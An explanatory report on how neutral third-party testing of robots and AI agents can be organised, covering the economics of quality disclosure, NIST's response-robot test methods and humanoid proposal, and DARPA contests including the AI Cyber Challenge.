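# Institutional designs for neutral third-party testing of robots and AI agents

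## What is neutral third-party testing, and why would rivals agree to it?

Neutral third-party testing is the measurement of a product by a body that neither makes nor buys it, under rules that favour no competitor. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces its American roots to the 19th century. The Chicago Board of Trade set up a system for grading wheat in 1848, and in 1894 an association of fire insurers founded a bureau that tested electrical fittings for a fee. That bureau became Underwriters Laboratories, and it let careful manufacturers distinguish themselves from careless ones. Makers of robots and AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps) now face the same choice between publishing their own numbers and accepting a shared test that none of them controls.

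### Who tests, and what comes out

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the standard vocabulary. In a first-party test, the maker tests its own product. In a second-party test, someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, tests it. A third-party tester is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party. ISO and IEC also class regulators and consumer organisations as second parties because they represent users. Everyday usage is looser. Dranove and Jin list *Consumer Reports*, the American product-testing magazine, as a third-party certifier, and most people would agree.

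Tests, ratings, certificates and audits are also different things, though people use the words interchangeably. Suppose a laboratory has a robot arm lift a box 100 times and the arm succeeds 92 times. That count is a test result. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a test result does not include a statement that the product is good enough. If the laboratory converts the count into four stars out of five so that buyers can compare arms, it has issued a rating. A certificate is a third party's formal statement that the arm meets a fixed requirement, say 90 lifts in 100. If the maker issues that statement about its own arm, it is called a "declaration". An auditor gathers records and other evidence and judges how far they meet requirements set in advance. Audits often examine how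 a firm works, so an AI company could pass an audit of its testing procedures even if no outsider had ever run its model.

Accreditation is a check on the laboratory itself, in which an outside body formally recognises it as competent and impartial for a stated kind of test. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies make a first-party declaration of their own compliance with the relevant standard, although some also submit to assessment by their peers.

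### Independence without neutrality, and the reverse

An independent tester is free from financial, organisational and personal control by anyone with a stake in the result. A test is neutral if its rules and conduct favour no competitor. A university laboratory that takes no money from robot makers is independent, but its test would not be neutral if it mounted its cameras in the positions that one maker's software was designed for.

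A test can favor one competitor without anyone intending it. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) compares robot policies, the trained models that turn a robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements. At one workstation, the front camera was misaligned for every policy except MolmoAct 2. This error could only have hurt MolmoAct 2's competitors, though the effect may have been small because a second camera still showed the whole scene.

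The opposite case is a test run fairly but funded in part by a company with a stake in the result. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine robot policies at the University of Texas at Dallas, training all nine on the same 500 demonstrations and scoring them on the same starting scenes. Part of the funding came from NVIDIA, which makes GR00T, one of the nine. There is no sign that the money affected the results, in which GR00T came second on familiar tasks and third on altered ones. Still, a rival with a poor score would have grounds to ask whether it had. A rival deciding whether to enter next year's round would also want to know who could influence the testers before then, however fair this year's rules were.

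### Why robots and agents are harder to test

A model that answers fixed questions is fairly easy to test, because every model gets the same questions and no answer changes a later question. An agent, by contrast, edits a file, runs the program, reads the error message and decides what to try next, so its first choice determines what it sees before making its second.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated. They ran software agents through SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, ten times for each configuration, for 60,000 runs in all. The score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. Two runs of one agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small early difference grew into a different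 strategy. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not eliminate the variation. A leaderboard could honestly report any of three figures for one agent: it solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

These were open models of middling strength, and the best of them was more consistent, so the spread may well be narrower for the strongest agents. But developers advertise gains of two or three points, which could be luck. Results also vary between runs outside software engineering. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) covers a company system that searches documents before it answers. Its runs diverged mostly when the system planned its searches, before it wrote anything, and in 185 cases two runs produced contradictory factual claims.

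The computing resources available during a test also affect scores. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic's engineers varied the computing power given to agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Scores differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and least computing power, more than the margin between the top places on some leaderboards. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used the same method to recalibrate each task's time, processor and memory allowances in version 4.0.

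Robots are worse, because nobody can reset the physical world to an identical state. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, names object placement, lighting and hardware wear as things that change a task's difficulty between trials. In the ArmnetBench comparison a carton and some velcro wore out along the way. The clearest numbers come from Huang and colleagues, who disturbed their own set-up on purpose. They gave two policies, an older method named ACT and a newer one named π0.5, a towel to fold, with 15 attempts under each condition:

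| Condition | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Box lighting off | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Wrist camera moved 2 cm | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Moving the camera two centimetres turned a clear win into a tie. With only fifteen attempts, the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop from 1.00 to 0.40 is too large to dismiss. Whoever sets up the test bench can therefore affect the ranking, even unknowingly.

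### Why a firm would submit

The main argument for entering a neutral test, despite the good reasons to stay away, starts from the fact that buyers cannot see how good a product is. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that when buyers judge a product by the average of its kind, most of the reward for good quality goes to the whole group rather than to the maker of the good product.

*Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) gives a numerical example using used cars. A good car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, while a bad one is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. If half the cars are bad and buyers cannot tell which, they will offer at most $1,500. That is less than a good car is worth to its owner, so only bad cars are sold. A robot maker that spends heavily on reliability faces the same problem as the owner of a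 good car if buyers cannot tell its machines from the rest.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers of 1981, argued that if sellers know their own quality and can prove it for free, nearly all of them will. Suppose three makers have robots worth 90, 70 and 50. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they value each untested robot at the average of the untested, which is 70. Once a free, credible test is available, the maker of the robot worth 90 submits it, because 90 is more than 70. The average of the two untested robots is then 60, so the maker of the robot worth 70 submits too. Buyers can then infer that the one untested robot is worth 50. Economists call this process "unravelling".

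If the test costs 15, the maker of the robot worth 90 still gains 20 by submitting it, which leaves 5 after the fee. The maker of the robot worth 70 would gain only 10, less than the fee, so it doesn't submit. Buyers then value both untested robots at 60, which is 10 more than the weaker one is worth.

| Maker's true quality | No test | Free test | Test costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | 90 | 75 |
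| 70 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 50 | 70 | 50 | 60 |

Both of the better makers enter if the fee is below 10, and no maker enters if it is above 20. If an outside sponsor covered a little more than 5 of the fee of 15, the middle maker would enter.

In Autor's own version, the sellers own paintings and can refuse a low price, and the result is harsher. When an appraisal costs $5,000, owners who value their paintings below $10,000 do not get them appraised and cannot sell them.

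In the table, the best maker wants the test to exist, the worst does not, and the middle one is indifferent if the test is free and worse off if it costs 15. So the theory explains why a strong firm enters a test that is already running, but it does much less to explain why rivals would agree to create one.

Rivals may agree partly because the alternative to testing may be worse than the first column suggests. In Akerlof's model, distrust can shrink the market or kill it, and Dranove and Jin note that firms in such markets sometimes band together to disclose quality for that reason. For newcomers, a good score can also make up for the lack of an established brand. Strong reviews in *Consumer Reports*, for example, are conventionally credited with helping Japanese carmakers enter the American market in the 1970s. Often the firm has little choice. The US National Academies give three reasons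 why a manufacturer uses an independent laboratory: it may want outside confirmation of its own results, a customer may make testing a condition of sale, or a regulator may order it. AI companies give similar reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that its members bring in outside assessors to confirm internal findings, try methods the company did not use, and supply expertise it lacks.

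Unravelling also depends on assumptions that fit robots and agents poorly. One is that quality runs along a single scale. In the Dallas comparison, π0.5 came first on familiar tasks and MolmoAct 2 on altered ones, so the "90" depends on which tasks the tester picks. Another is that makers know their own quality, which is doubtful when scores move by several points between runs. A weak maker can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that has never measured its quality. Buyers must also notice silence and assume the worst, which they frequently fail to do. Average hospitals, for example, don't advertise their rankings as highly ranked ones do, apparently without much penalty. Dranove and Jin conclude from the wider evidence that unravelling often fails in practice.

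### What else it costs to enter

A tester who examines a system closely can learn how it works, and this may concern a company more than the testing fee. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues observe in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that companies are most nervous about this before release, when competitors have not yet seen the product. The Frontier Model Forum says outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests in full without sensitive company information.

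Firms that agree to testing also risk ranking badly, and noise adds to that risk. A firm that performs as well as its rival might lose a public comparison because of one unlucky run, and the rival is unlikely to mention the margin of error when it advertises the result.

A rival may have written the rules. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. A design standard requires copper of a certain gauge and diameter, so a steel pipe fails however strong it is. A copper firm on the drafting committee could therefore gain an advantage through the rules alone, without cheating later. ISO/IEC use "members" for those who help develop, revise or approve a testing scheme's rules, and "participants" for those who only follow them. A firm has good reason to hesitate before joining as a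 participant if its main competitor is a member.

### Five choices

Anyone who designs a shared test has to settle five things, and each of them bears on those costs.

1. Who writes the rules? Makers know the technology best and have the most to gain from tilting them. NIST's answer for rescue robots was a set of test methods (written, repeatable ways to measure a capability) that makers and emergency responders could share.
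2. Who pays? The size of the fee decides who enters. Its source matters as well, because a tester that depends on repeat business from the companies it tests has a reason to please them.
3. Who runs the trials? The maker can get the best out of its own machine, but whoever sets the lights and the cameras can move the score. Thurnherr and colleagues treat developing an evaluation, conducting it and interpreting it as separate jobs, which different bodies can hold.
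4. Who sees the results? Publication informs buyers and exposes the losers. Private results may draw in nervous firms, and they leave buyers judging by the average.
5. How does anyone check the results? A tester can repeat the runs, or a second site can try to get the same answer. Without some such check, a firm that loses by three points has no way to tell a better rival from a crooked camera.

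## How did NIST get robot makers and emergency responders to share one set of tests?

NIST began testing rescue robots because firefighters and bomb technicians could not tell which ones worked. Tom Haus, a Los Angeles fire captain, watched robots fail to cross the rubble of the twin towers after the September 2001 attacks. On the website of the Service to America Medals, an award for federal employees, Philip Mattson of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) recalls enthusiastic people bringing robots to disaster sites where the responders had no idea what the robots could do or how to use them. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi, who work on the NIST programme, add that many teams already owned robots but had trouble deploying them, and that it was hard to "sift through the marketing" for new ones.

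Response robots, as NIST calls them, are mostly remote-controlled. A bomb squad drives one up to a suspicious package, or a rescue team sends one into a collapsed building, while the operator stays at a safe distance.

DHS started the work with NIST in fiscal year 2004. It has been the main sponsor since, with further support from the Justice Department, the Army and other military bodies, according to NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots*. The first step was to ask responders what they wanted. *Statement of Requirements for Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards* (Messina, Jacoff and colleagues, 2005) describes three workshops between November 2004 and February 2005 with members of twenty federal search-and-rescue task forces. The responders began with the openings a robot would have to get through, such as a 2-inch bore hole or a 24-inch triangular gap. They produced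 more than 100 requirements and voted on which mattered for each kind of robot. NIST planned for robot developers to join at the next stage, when the requirements would be turned into tests.

DHS also gave robot makers a reason to take part. It chose ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards, to host the work, and the first meeting took place in December 2005. According to the minutes (ASTM, 2005), Elena Messina of NIST explained that DHS needed standards in place before it would fund any purchase of robots. Makers that wanted that money therefore had an interest in what the standards required. Messina compared the planned result to the listings in *Consumer Reports*, where readers trust the measurements and then buy according to their own needs.

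### One test, taken apart

Every NIST test method has an apparatus, a procedure, a metric and a fault condition. The stair test is an easy one to picture.

The apparatus is a flight of stairs between two side walls. A tester can set the stairs as steep as 45 degrees, fit wooden or steel treads, and wet them. The walls stand 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4 metres apart, and the tester chooses the width to match where the robot will work, not the robot's size. A robot that has to board an aircraft and drive down the aisle is tested on the narrowest stairs. A safety rope keeps the robot from falling.

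In the scripted procedure, the operator sits out of sight and usually out of earshot of the stairs, and drives the robot over them up to 30 times. The operator has to rely on the robot's cameras and controls, as in a real emergency.

The metric is the number of completed repetitions. The tester also calculates a rate per minute, but speed is secondary because NIST did not want every test to become a race.

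A fault is any failure that stops the run of repetitions, such as a stuck robot or a crash of the operator's software. *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, by Messina, Huang and colleagues, includes a sample score sheet with invented data. The robot's right track comes off on the 7th repetition, the robot flips over on the 13th, and a camera falls off on the 28th. The tester also pauses on the 22nd to replace the safety rope, which doesn't count as a fault. The robot has three faults in 30 repetitions, the most the rules allow for demonstrating 80% reliability with 80% confidence, NIST's usual target.

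After a fault, the operator has ten minutes to repair the robot at the start line, using the tools that came with it and perhaps some tape, but no spare parts. A separate form for each repair records the symptom, the remedy and the tools used, so the maker leaves with a list of everything that broke.

The test equipment is cheap. Many of the props are made from a common type of plywood, whose surface grips about as well as dusty concrete, and others are plastic pipes and buckets from a hardware shop. A robot maker can therefore build the stairs in its own workshop and find out how badly its robot performs before anyone else does. For four training exercises in 2015, NIST built four identical sets of seven obstacle lanes. Each set packed into eight boxes and took about six hours to put up.

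### The test is standard, the robot is not

NIST chose not to write a specification for a standard robot, with a fixed size, shape and set of connectors, because it reasoned that such a specification can hold back new designs. This choice also removes much of the suspicion raised by Carnahan and Phelps's copper-pipe example, since a maker cannot get its own design written into rules that don't specify one.

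For example, one buyer of small scouting robots wanted a robot that soldiers could throw over a wall, so NIST built a wall 2.4 metres high. In the test, someone throws the robot over the wall at least ten times. After each landing, the operator has to drive the robot around a circle, read labels on a barrel and listen for numbers playing inside the barrel. Messina and Huang's guide describes engineers "reluctantly" throwing their own machines. Some then changed the wheels or materials. One developer found a way to keep the robot's heading and orientation steady in flight, which people writing a specification for a standard robot probably wouldn't have thought to request.

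NIST publishes the methods and wants makers to practise them. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* states that the tests "are not intended to surprise anybody". Adam Jacoff, the project leader, told EHS Today's *Hardware Heroes* that the idea is to build the test "in your own shop and practice". Practice doesn't undermine these tests, as it would a test that depended on secret questions, because they directly measure what buyers want to know, such as whether a robot can climb wet steel stairs thirty times in a row.

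A robot that passes the tests may still be unable to climb a heap of broken concrete. In its founding statement, the ASTM group warned against treating success in the tests as proof of success anywhere else. Messina and colleagues argue that a robot that fails the relevant tests will probably fail the mission, and that one that passes is much more likely to succeed. That seems right, but they don't compare test scores with results in the field.

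The best field evidence for the tests is an anecdote. Satoshi Tadokoro, a Japanese engineer, repeatedly brought a robot named Quince to the NIST course. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Quince was the only robot to reach the upper floors of the damaged reactor building. Tadokoro told NIST that Quince would not exist without the test methods.

### Who gets a vote

ASTM's E54.09 committee, which earlier documents call E54.08.01, approves the test methods. Users, robot developers and test administrators have equal representation on the committee. A draft goes to a ballot only after responders and testers have tried out the apparatus. A robot maker can therefore be a "member" in the ISO/IEC sense and object to a biased test before it becomes a standard.

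Getting robot makers and responders equally represented took some work. Of the 49 people on the list for the first meeting in 2005, about fifteen came from fire departments and rescue teams, eight from NIST, and five from the robot makers iRobot, Remotec and Automatika. NIST staff led three of the five working groups that found a leader that day, and one of the action items was to keep recruiting, "especially manufacturers". The makers got a say, but responders had already set the agenda and NIST did much of the drafting. This was probably better for neutrality than having the makers do the drafting, because a maker has less to fear from a government engineer than from a rival's engineer.

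### From the workshop to the bomb squad

NIST develops a test through several kinds of event, which draw different audiences. At a workshop, users and engineers break a mission down into elementary tasks and sketch an apparatus for each. NIST then tries out the apparatus on many robots at competitions, especially RoboCupRescue.

Next come validation exercises, which NIST calls "somewhat public". The sixth took place in March 2010 at Disaster City, a training ground in Texas with collapsed buildings and derailed trains. NIST invited thirty responders and every suitable robot (NIST, 2010). The responders check whether the test resembles their work, and the developers hear from them directly. The exercise also shows whether a test distinguishes between robots, because if every robot passes, or none does, the apparatus needs changing.

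Jacoff told the radio host Tom Temin in 2021 that NIST saw "a lot of abject failure first time in". One robot with advanced mobility in its name ended up on its back as soon as it met something like a rubble pile. Its engineers later came back with a better machine.

A full assessment of a robot, by contrast, is private. (Jacoff also described the evaluations to Temin as "very public", but went on to talk about the competitions.) The tester first photographs and records the robot's exact configuration, including the batteries and radio, and the robot then goes through 20 to 30 tests without changes. This matters because a change that improves performance on one test can worsen it on another. An added arm, for example, may help a robot open doors but make it worse on stairs. If the maker could add and remove the arm between tests, the robot would get a combined score that it couldn't achieve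 in any single configuration.

The maker supplies the operator, so the result shows the best the robot can do in expert hands. This helps the maker in one way, but it also removes the most obvious excuse for a bad score, an unskilled operator. It also gives buyers an upper limit on what to expect. Messina and colleagues advise that no developer should promise more than its own expert achieved.

The record-keeping also protects the maker. The operator and the tester both initial the score sheet straight after the trial. Four cameras simultaneously record the robot, the operator's hands and the operator's screen, so people can consult the footage if they disagree about what went wrong. The test team checks the data twice, then the maker reviews it and can raise objections with the test director, who makes a final check.

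The last kind of event trains the people who will use the robot. The expert's score counts as 100%, so a bomb technician using the same model might learn that he or she works at 45% of the expert's rate. NIST suggests calling anyone below 40% a novice and anyone at 80% or above an expert, but lets each organisation set its own cut-offs. More than 250 bomb technicians have used the tests this way.

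### Who sees whose name

After a round of assessments, NIST draws bar charts comparing all the robots in a class. The sponsor of the round, usually an agency that wants to buy robots, gets the charts with every robot named. Each maker gets the same charts with only its own robot named.

One such chart from NIST covers eight small robots. On gravel, the fastest moved at 75 metres a minute and the other seven at between 30 and 38. The maker of the robot that scored 32 would learn that its robot came fourth, close to second place but far behind first. It would not learn who came first, though with only eight robots in the class it might well guess, and it could not put a rival's bad score in an advertisement.

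A maker can also abstain, either by skipping a test that doesn't suit its robot or by declining to release a poor result. In both cases the score sheet is marked "ABSTAINED" and the bar is missing from the chart. Messina and colleagues say this lets developers attempt a test and learn from it "without consequence".

That last phrase is a bit generous, because the sponsor can see that a result is missing. The guide tells buyers to treat a missing result on a mission-critical test as a failure until the robot passes the test. This is close to the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, and it has a better chance of working here than with hospitals, because a procurement officer will notice one missing bar in a chart full of them.

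The rule has two weaknesses. The same word covers a robot that has no arm and a robot whose arm failed, so the buyer has to check the robot's configuration to tell them apart. Makers may also repeat a test until they get a satisfactory result, which gives a mediocre robot more chances to do well by luck. NIST limits this second problem. The first trial can stop at ten repetitions if nothing has gone wrong, but every later trial must run the full 30.

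The guide also advises buyers to have the maker's expert repeat the chosen tests on the delivered robot, which should reach at least 80% of the original score. A maker that sent an unusually good machine to the assessment would have trouble reaching that score with an ordinary one.

### How far the tests spread

NIST now counts more than 50 test methods in the suite, covering ground, aerial and maritime robots. When NIST last broke the figure down, around 2014, fifteen were formal ASTM standards and the rest were at earlier stages of the ASTM process. Jacoff and colleagues count more than ten sites worldwide with the entire suite and several dozen with parts of it. *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, a 2016 slide deck by Jacoff, reports that 110 of the 466 bomb squads in the United States had requested facilities.

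Buyers have used the ground-robot tests to specify more than $60 million worth of robots. About half of that probably comes from one customer, a military organisation for countering roadside bombs, which chose 27 of the tests and bought roughly $32 million worth of light scouting robots for Afghanistan. The $60 million figure dates back at least to Jacoff and colleagues' account of the 2015 exercises, and it was still on NIST's website after an update in October 2024. American agencies spend tens of millions of dollars a year on such robots, so the documented purchases equal at most a few years of that spending.

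Still, buyers making smaller purchases used the tests as DHS wanted. Bomb squads around Washington picked 29 tests to choose a robot for suspicious packages on buses and trains. New York's fire department used the course to work out what it needed, compare the robots on sale and check the one it bought on delivery.

### No pass mark and no league table

NIST reports how a robot performed, such as 27 successful stair climbs out of 30, and leaves the fire department to decide whether that is good enough. In Carnahan and Phelps's terms, the programme produces test results but not ratings or certificates. NIST doesn't publish an overall ranking either. When it described the programme around 2014, no robot had excelled in every test, so a ranking would need weights for stairs, radio range and grip, and a bomb squad would choose different weights from a mine-rescue team.

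This is a large part of the attraction for makers, since nobody fails and nobody comes last in public. It works less well for buyers who did not sponsor a round. A large agency that sponsors one gets a chart with all the names on it. A small-town fire department doesn't automatically get one, though NIST did plan to put the data on a DHS website for responders. The department also has to know which tests matter for its work, which is hard for people who may buy only one robot in a decade.

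The programme also depends heavily on a few people and one main source of money. When the guide appeared, NIST had run or hosted all the tests in its database, and sites in Japan, Germany and Texas were only about to contribute. Jacoff attended the first ASTM meeting in 2005, and NIST still listed him as project leader in 2024. DHS paid for most of the work. This is a strength, because the money comes from the buyers' side and NIST has no reason to favour the makers. But a change of priorities at DHS could damage the programme more than any complaint from a robot company.

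### The same idea for humanoids

In April 2026 NIST proposed a similar test for humanoid robots. Its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* describes a small set of tasks for walking, handling objects and working in tight spaces, mostly adapted from the existing test methods. The tasks represent the minimum a buyer should expect from a humanoid on sale today. According to NIST, nobody has rigorously compared humanoids since the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster robots whose tests NIST designed in 2013 and 2014.

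Mattson would have recognised the complaint behind the proposal. Aaron Prather, who runs ASTM's robotics programme, pointed out that humanoid makers have attracted billions in investment without any agreed way to measure what their robots can do. "Marketing videos have filled the gap," he wrote in a comment that appears in The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026).

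NIST plans to build a limited number of the test rigs and give them away to American humanoid makers and established regional test facilities. Everyone else can work from the published designs. A maker can run the tests at its own site, or take its robot to NIST or a participating facility. Before sharing any data, the maker and NIST sign an agreement that protects the maker's intellectual property and specifies whether it may be named. NIST will then combine the results to describe the state of the art.

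| | Response robots | Humanoid proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who says what matters | Responders first, then a committee that includes makers | Makers and researchers, in talks with NIST |
| Who runs the trials | NIST or another test facility | The maker, NIST or a regional facility |
| Who sees named scores | The sponsor | Depends on each agreement |
| Who is waiting to buy | Often the sponsor | No particular buyer |

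These terms are easier on makers than the old ones, so the proposal may well attract more of them, but buyers would learn less from the results. A test in the maker's own workshop is a first-party test, even if the rig is good, and NIST has not yet explained how it would check the result. Combined results also don't solve Akerlof's problem, because buyers still can't tell which robots are better. The maker of the best humanoid therefore gains little by taking part unless its agreement lets it show its own score.

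The humanoid proposal has no buyer behind it so far, and that may matter most. Response-robot makers put up with failing in front of firefighters because DHS and the military had money to spend and wanted to see test results before buying. When The Robot Report covered the humanoid proposal in late May, NIST was still asking makers which tasks to include and whether they would take part.

China has taken a different approach. Its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, set minimum figures. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) lists a walking speed of at least one metre per second on flat ground without a load, and a success rate of at least 90% when picking up rigid objects with one arm. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which led the drafting of the motion control standard, also has its own robot, Tiangong Ultra, which won a 100-metre race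 at this year's World Humanoid Robot Games in 8.64 seconds. E Lei, the centre's head of standards, says the figures came from repeated discussions with leading firms, start-ups and users, and are meant as a floor.

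## What did DARPA and RoboCup learn from running contests between rival teams?

Prize money can bring rivals to a shared test. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run prize contests for robots since 2004. In a DARPA challenge, the agency writes the rules, builds the course, judges the results and provides the money. In RoboCup, an international competition that began with robot soccer, people from the competing teams help write the rules.

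Hauser, Watson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* that laboratories often test a robot under conditions that suit it too well. Contests fix this problem by making every team perform away from its own laboratory, at a time it didn't choose and on a course it doesn't control.

### The Robotics Challenge

The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 prompted the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015. DARPA wanted robots that could open doors, use tools and close valves in a damaged building while a human supervised from a distance.

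Teams could enter DARPA's contest in several ways. Some received DARPA money to build both a robot and its software. Teams that wrote only software competed first in a shared simulator, where they guided a virtual robot through three tasks in June 2013. The six best won funding and an Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics. IEEE Spectrum noted that the simulator opened the contest to people who could never have afforded the hardware. Other teams entered on a self-funded track.

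Sixteen teams brought real robots to the Trials in December 2013 and competed in eight tasks for up to 32 points. SCHAFT, a Tokyo company, scored 27, seven more than any other team. DARPA offered eight teams up to $1 million each to continue. SCHAFT, which Google had bought, then moved to the self-funded track and later withdrew to work on its first commercial product. Unravelling explains why a strong maker enters a test, but SCHAFT had already shown how good its robot was, so it had little more to prove by entering again and could have lost.

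The Finals took place in California in June 2015. The robots had no power cords or safety ropes, and DARPA deliberately degraded their radio link. Each team had two one-hour attempts at a set of eight tasks. According to Robohub, seven tasks came from the previous round and the eighth was a surprise. DARPA scored each team on its better attempt and used time to break ties.

Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. KAIST, from South Korea, finished in 44 minutes 28 seconds and won $2 million. IHMC, from Florida, took 50:26 and won $1 million, and Tartan Rescue, from Pittsburgh, took 55:15 and won $500,000. Four teams scored nothing. KAIST had scored only 8 out of 32 points at the Trials. It was on the self-funded track, so it could not have competed if DARPA had admitted only the teams it funded.

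IHMC, ViGIR and HKU all used the same model of robot, Atlas, but scored 8, 3 and 0 respectively, so the differences between them must have come mostly from software, operators, preparation and luck.

As sponsor, DARPA could also change the contest late. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) reports that the team behind Momaro, a four-legged robot with wheels, had designed it for more and harder tasks, but DARPA reduced their number and difficulty shortly before the Finals. Momaro came fourth, with seven points in only 34 minutes. The change was fair in that it applied to every team, but it wasted the effort of any team that had prepared for the harder version, and teams had no vote on it.

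### The Subterranean Challenge

From 2018 to 2021, DARPA sent robots underground to look for objects such as backpacks, helmets and dummy survivors. One track used real robots and the other simulated ones. DARPA let teams choose their own hardware. Six of the eight finalists with real robots had DARPA funding, according to *ArtPlanner* (2023). Teams could earn that funding during the contest. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes how one team won it through consistent results at two earlier events, then bought better robots.

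Teams knew in advance what kinds of objects to look for but had never seen the course. At the earlier events, a team typically had half an hour to set up and an hour to search. It could bring up to ten people, but only one of them could control the robots or look at their data, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021). To score a point, a team had to report the right type of object and an accurate position. To discourage guessing, DARPA allowed only 25 reports for 20 objects, according to *NeBula* (2021).

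For the final, DARPA built a course with 40 objects in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. Each team had two 30-minute preliminary runs, but a single 60-minute prize run decided the result. The top two teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, both found 23 objects, and the tie-break favoured the team that had scored its last point earlier. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that CERBERUS made its last find with more than a minute left and CSIRO with less than 30 seconds left, so CERBERUS won the $2 million.

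Judging teams on a single run also penalizes a team heavily if something goes wrong that day. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that in the first preliminary run for CoSTAR, which brought eight robots, a camera failure disabled the system that recorded objects, so the robots explored successfully but reported nothing. In the prize run, further deployment failures reduced both the distance the robots covered and the team's score. We can't tell from the scores how CoSTAR would have done if its equipment had worked.

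### The AI Cyber Challenge

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025), each team built an AI system that had to find and repair security flaws in open-source programs without human help. It is the DARPA contest closest to a test of AI agents, and DARPA could control conditions much more tightly than in the underground courses of its Subterranean Challenge.

DARPA planned to award $29.5 million in prizes, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024). Up to seven small businesses would receive $1 million each based on a written proposal. Other teams entered an open track with no starting money, and the same scoring applied to both tracks. The semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven, each of which won $2 million. The top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

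To keep the judges independent, the rules also barred them from competing and required them to disclose any conflict of interest with a team. DARPA's employees and support contractors, and members of their households, could not enter either. Nor could companies that had signed agreements to support the contest, or their staff working on that support. This mattered because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were donating access to the models that the teams' systems would use.

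#### Inside the sandbox

In the AIxCC final, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. Submissions made after a team exceeded either budget did not count. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), teams lost access to their own systems when the round opened, and the systems could reach only approved parts of the internet. The systems ran unattended for about 143 hours.

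The teams in AIxCC had equal budgets, and none spent the full amount. According to the organisers' closing presentation, total spending was $359,000 out of a possible $945,000. So money probably didn't decide the result, although low spending can also mean that a system crashed early.

DARPA kept the choice of software secret until the round began. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs, writing most of them by hand so that no AI model could have seen them in its training data. Before the scored round, teams had three unscored rounds to find out whether their systems worked at all. The first had two tasks and a much smaller budget, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025).

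#### How the points worked

A system earned up to 2 points for demonstrating a flaw, 6 for repairing one, and 1 for judging correctly whether somebody else's bug report was genuine. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. A system could also link its findings about the same flaw, which earned up to 7 points if the links were right and lost up to 7 if they were wrong. DARPA then multiplied the total for each task by an accuracy factor:

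A = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. Suppose a system demonstrates a flaw immediately, for 2 points, and repairs it halfway through the allotted time, for 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points, making a total of 6.5. If half of its submissions were accurate, A is 0.94 and the score drops to 6.1. If only a quarter were accurate, A is 0.68 and the score drops to 4.4. A few mistakes barely lower the score, but a system that submits indiscriminately loses a lot.

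DARPA developed these rules partly by correcting mistakes in earlier ones. In the semifinal, a system could earn repair points only for flaws it had demonstrated itself, which penalised systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. In the final, DARPA checked each repair against the demonstrations from all the teams.

#### The results, and what lay behind them

Team Atlanta won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits scored 219.4, Theori 210.7, and Lacrosse, last of the seven teams, 9.6. Together, the teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. DARPA had first announced 70 planted flaws. A correction in its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lowered that number to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%.

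For *SoK*, the most thorough post-mortem, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code of all seven systems and the organisers' records. They conclude that stability explains most of the gap in scores. One program in the third phase needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably overwhelmed the systems of both Trail of Bits and Theori. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second at demonstrating flaws, but it lost most of its repair points because of a bug in its submission software and finished sixth.

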